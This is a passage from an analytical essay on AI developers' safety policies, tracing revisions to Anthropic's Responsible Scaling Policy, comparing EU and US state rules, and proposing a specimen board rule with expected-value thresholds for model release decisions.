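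In a review of its first year under the rules, Anthropic listed four ways it had fallen short of them. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and thought the delay had made them better. It had replaced some placeholder tests with stronger ones, although the policy could be read as requiring an amendment first. Some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and one set was not designed to show the required safety buffer, which nobody could yet predict with confidence. Anthropic judged that none of this had created more than minimal risk and concluded that it needed more flexibility. The first two cases support that conclusion, because following the rules to the letter would have produced worse tests. The missing techniques were poor work, which a looser rule would not have prevented.

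| Version | In force from | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Set safeguards for each level of ability, with a pause if they aren't ready |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | An argument that the model is well below each threshold replaces preset tests; full assessments every six months instead of three |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Anthropic no longer has to define the next level's tests ahead of time |
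| 2.2 | May 2025 | The ASL-3 security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Risk Reports, public goals and recommendations for the whole industry; no implied promise to pause alone |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Clearer threshold for automated AI research; explicit freedom to pause |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers |
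| 3.3 | May 2026 | New threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | Narrower threshold for automated AI research; Anthropic must disclose that it has made redactions |

On February 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating the work of an entry-level AI researcher, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it liked. Crossing the threshold would have required Anthropic to explain how it had reduced the risk from misaligned models to an acceptable level. It published a report on sabotage risk anyway, but version 3.0 removed the threshold two weeks later.

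Version 3.0 kept existing safeguards as firm commitments and turned tougher ones, such as protecting the model's weights from hostile states, into recommendations for the whole industry. In place of the commitments it dropped, Anthropic promised to publish its Risk Reports, including how they weigh benefits against risks. It also set public goals, which it calls ambitious but not binding.

Anthropic's main reason was its argument about careless rivals, but it had also found that listing controls for future abilities was "overly rigid". GovAI reports a further reason. The company had an incentive not to declare that it had reached a threshold, because doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. A board that sets a harsh default can therefore bias the judgement about whether the default applies.

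Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, accepts that its biggest change was giving up the implied promise to pause alone. He says a voluntary pause was never a core aim of such policies. He had hoped that governments would use the policies as a minimum for regulation if political will was strong, and thought they might be the best available protection if it was weak. He now considers sufficient regulation unlikely. He also stresses that the ASL-3 safeguards took a lot of work, and claims that no company can yet meet the highest security standards. A rule that demanded those standards would force a company to either stop or break the rule.

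GovAI at first disliked the new version but came to view it more positively. Anthropic could have kept its promise and paused, kept it but used an escape clause in a footnote about careless rivals, or dropped it openly. GovAI prefers the last option to a promise the company would not keep. But it notes that a pause would have been a credible signal of danger, and that a report calling the risk unacceptable while justifying release won't cause the same reaction. It also thinks Anthropic could have made more firm commitments without giving up much, such as requiring the board's approval for models above a certain capability level. That seems right, since requiring approval wouldn't force the company to stop when its rivals continued.

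An outsider can't easily tell whether a company has loosened a rule because it doesn't suit the risk or because it has become burdensome. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the requirement that the ASL-3 security standard protect against sophisticated insiders, in the same month that the company first applied the standard. Anthropic explained that the weapons threat came from large numbers of people getting unguarded access, which a jailbreak is more likely to give them than a theft. The explanation may well be correct, but the timing makes it hard to trust. A company can avoid that suspicion by applying amendments only to models it hasn't started testing.

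The revisions since February have mostly strengthened the procedure, for example by giving the Trust new powers. The substantive rules have become stricter in some ways and looser in others. A model now meets the weapons threshold only if it can replace scarce world-class experts, whereas the old threshold required only significant help, but the new one also covers less extreme weapons. Anthropic also no longer sends the fully unredacted Risk Report to all staff with regular clearance.

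The public goals are easier to check than the old thresholds. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal, due by January 1, 2027, of finding jailbreaks at least as well as all its bug bounty participants combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met the goal on October 6. The goal had a deadline and a test, but Anthropic ran the comparison itself and would have faced only embarrassment for missing the deadline.

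Anthropic may yet return to firmer rules. *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the company plans a policy on the speed of AI development as well as on releases. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes Amodei calling for laws that block models that pass capability thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security". This is close to the rule his company stopped imposing on itself, and it fits Anthropic's argument that such rules work only if everyone has to follow them.

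### What the law fixes in advance

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) comes closest to requiring a default. Signing it is voluntary, but it gives companies a recognised way to show they comply with the EU's AI Act, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have signed. A signatory must write down in advance how it will decide whether each severe risk is acceptable, normally using measurable tiers of model ability, including at least one the model has not reached. It must also leave a safety margin for errors in its tests and safeguards. It may go ahead with development, release or use only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must first reduce them, for instance by adding safeguards, or by restricting or withdrawing the model.

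The Code sets what happens once a company finds the risk unacceptable, but the company writes and applies the criteria for that finding. The Code doesn't determine whose view prevails when the company's experts disagree about whether the model meets those criteria, so a board needs its own rule for settling such disagreements.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company sets capability thresholds, applies safeguards, and reviews both when it decides whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. The law concerns catastrophes that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1bn of damage. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 1, 2027. It gives companies 72 hours to report a serious safety incident,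 while California generally allows 15 days. Neither state sets an acceptable level of risk.

These laws deter companies from breaking a published rule more than from changing it. Under SB 53, a company that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons, so it could loosen a rule, release a model and publish its explanation weeks later. Anthropic's voluntary policy is stricter and requires it to publish any change by the day it takes effect. The fines are also small. California can fine a company up to $1m per violation, which is 0.05% of the value of the release in the running example. GovAI notes that Anthropic wrote a separate document to meet its statutory duties, so a breach of the voluntary policy would not necessarily break the law.

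### The parts of a written rule

A rule needs a trigger that people can recognise when it happens. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research, which depends on whether AI has helped to double the pace of progress, shows how hard this is. Zinner reports that the company's August Risk Report put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2, while METR, which saw the private version, calculated 1.97 from its figures. METR considered a crossing plausible, but most of the relevant researchers at both organisations thought it more likely that the threshold had not been crossed. Anthropic also told investors that it had previously failed to notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. A trigger that requires experts to agree on a measurement will fail when they disagree, so a board would do better to make the disagreement itself the trigger, for example a written estimate above the break-even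 probability.

Anyone who has seen the evidence should be able to invoke the rule without a manager's permission. Anthropic's process for complaints about breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy is a useful model. Staff can report anonymously, they have more than one person to report to, and a complaint about the Responsible Scaling Officer can go to a board member.

The rule then has to specify what the company does by default and for how long. Anthropic is trying a simple version. Lotz reports that after training a model that "advances the frontier", Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research into more capable models. The action and the time limit are clear, but Anthropic will presumably decide for itself which models advance the frontier. If the default is to delay a release, the rule also has to state what question must be answered during the delay and what happens if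 time runs out.

Somebody must be able to override the rule, because it will sometimes be wrong and directors can't sign away their duty to use their judgement. But if a bare majority can suspend it on launch day, it will hardly bind them. Requiring a larger majority would make an override harder but still possible. Giving an outside body a say would also help. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust, which has no veto.

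The directors should record their reasons in a form that others can check. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) divides its argument about misaligned models into eight claims, which makes it easier to see where a critic disagrees. Its headings use words such as "unlikely" and "somewhat unlikely" for several of these claims, but a director would need numbers to compare them with a break-even probability of 1%.

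Disclosure works better if the company can't withhold everything. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, say that Anthropic had the right to veto the review they wrote for METR, though it made no redactions. Anthropic did redact key evidence from METR's later study of AI research at the company, but METR had kept the right to say that it had done so. A board could settle in advance what the company will always publish, such as the fact that a reviewer objected and what the directors decided.

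Anthropic commissions an outsider about once a year to check whether it followed its main procedures, without judging the outcomes. This suits decisions about rare disasters, where a good outcome is weak evidence of a good decision. A board's review of past decisions should also check the figures in its rule against newer evidence.

### A specimen rule

A short rule for the running example might read:

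1. The company may not fully release a model if a reviewer who has seen the test results files a written estimate that puts the probability of severe harm above 1% and explains how the harm would happen.
2. Any reviewer may file. The company secretary checks only that the estimate is complete, and sends it to all directors within a day.
3. Within seven days, and before they confer, the directors each write down the probability that the objector is right. The median is w. If w is below 7%, the company releases the model. From 7% to 25%, it runs one agreed test and releases the model only if it passes. Above 25% and up to 40%, it makes a limited release, provided that outside attackers have confirmed that the limits remove at least 80% of the risk. In all other cases it does not release the model.
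4. The test may take six weeks. An unclear or late result counts as a failure.
5. Three quarters of the directors, not counting the chief executive, may set the result aside. Nobody may amend the rule for a model whose testing has begun.
6. The minutes record each director's figure and reasons, and the objector receives a written answer.
7. Within 30 days the company publishes the fact that a reviewer objected, the board's decision and any override.
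8. A year later an outside reviewer checks whether the company followed the rule, and the board updates the figures for future models.

The limits in clause 3 are rounded from the earlier calculations. The test is the imperfect one from the earlier discussion of delay. It is worth running once w passes 7.3%. Above about 24%, a limited release that leaves 10% of the risk is better than the test. If the release leaves 20% of the risk, it is worthless once w passes 39%. The rule bases its upper limit on this more pessimistic figure as a safety margin.

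| w | What the rule does | Expected value | Expected value of immediate full release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Holds the model for one test | +$1.00bn | +$0.82bn |
| 30% | Allows a limited release | +$0.49bn | −$1.14bn |
| 60% | Refuses release | 0 | −$4.08bn |

At w = 10%, the model has an 83% chance of passing the test. A pass lowers w to 2.4%, and the company releases the model about six weeks late. A failure raises w to 47%, and the company withholds the model. Because the test is imperfect, slightly more than half of the models that fail will be safe.

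At w = 30%, the outside attackers have the most influence. The limited release is worth $0.49bn if the limits leave 10% of the risk and $0.17bn if they leave 20%. If the attackers find that 40% remains, clause 3 forbids the release, which would have an expected loss of $0.46bn.

At w = 60%, the company withholds the model without further testing. The safety margin has a cost here, because a limited release would be worth $0.19bn if the limits left only 10% of the risk. The release would lose $0.42bn if they left 20%.

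The rule fixes the limits but not the directors' estimates, so launch pressure can still lower w. If the directors again halve every weight, they write down 15% when the true w is 30%, and the rule requires a test worth $0.35bn instead of a limited release worth $0.49bn. A board that chose only between full release and refusal would have released the model at an estimate of 15%, with an expected loss of $1.14bn. The steps between release and refusal make moderate errors much cheaper, but they don't protect against a large one. Directors who wrote down 6% instead of 60% would release the model at once.

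The specimen rule would also work badly for an $8bn model. Unless the board had recalculated the limits before testing began, the rule would block a release worth $1.92bn at w = 60%. To release the model anyway, the directors would have to use the override in clause 5 and explain publicly why they had released a model they thought was probably dangerous.
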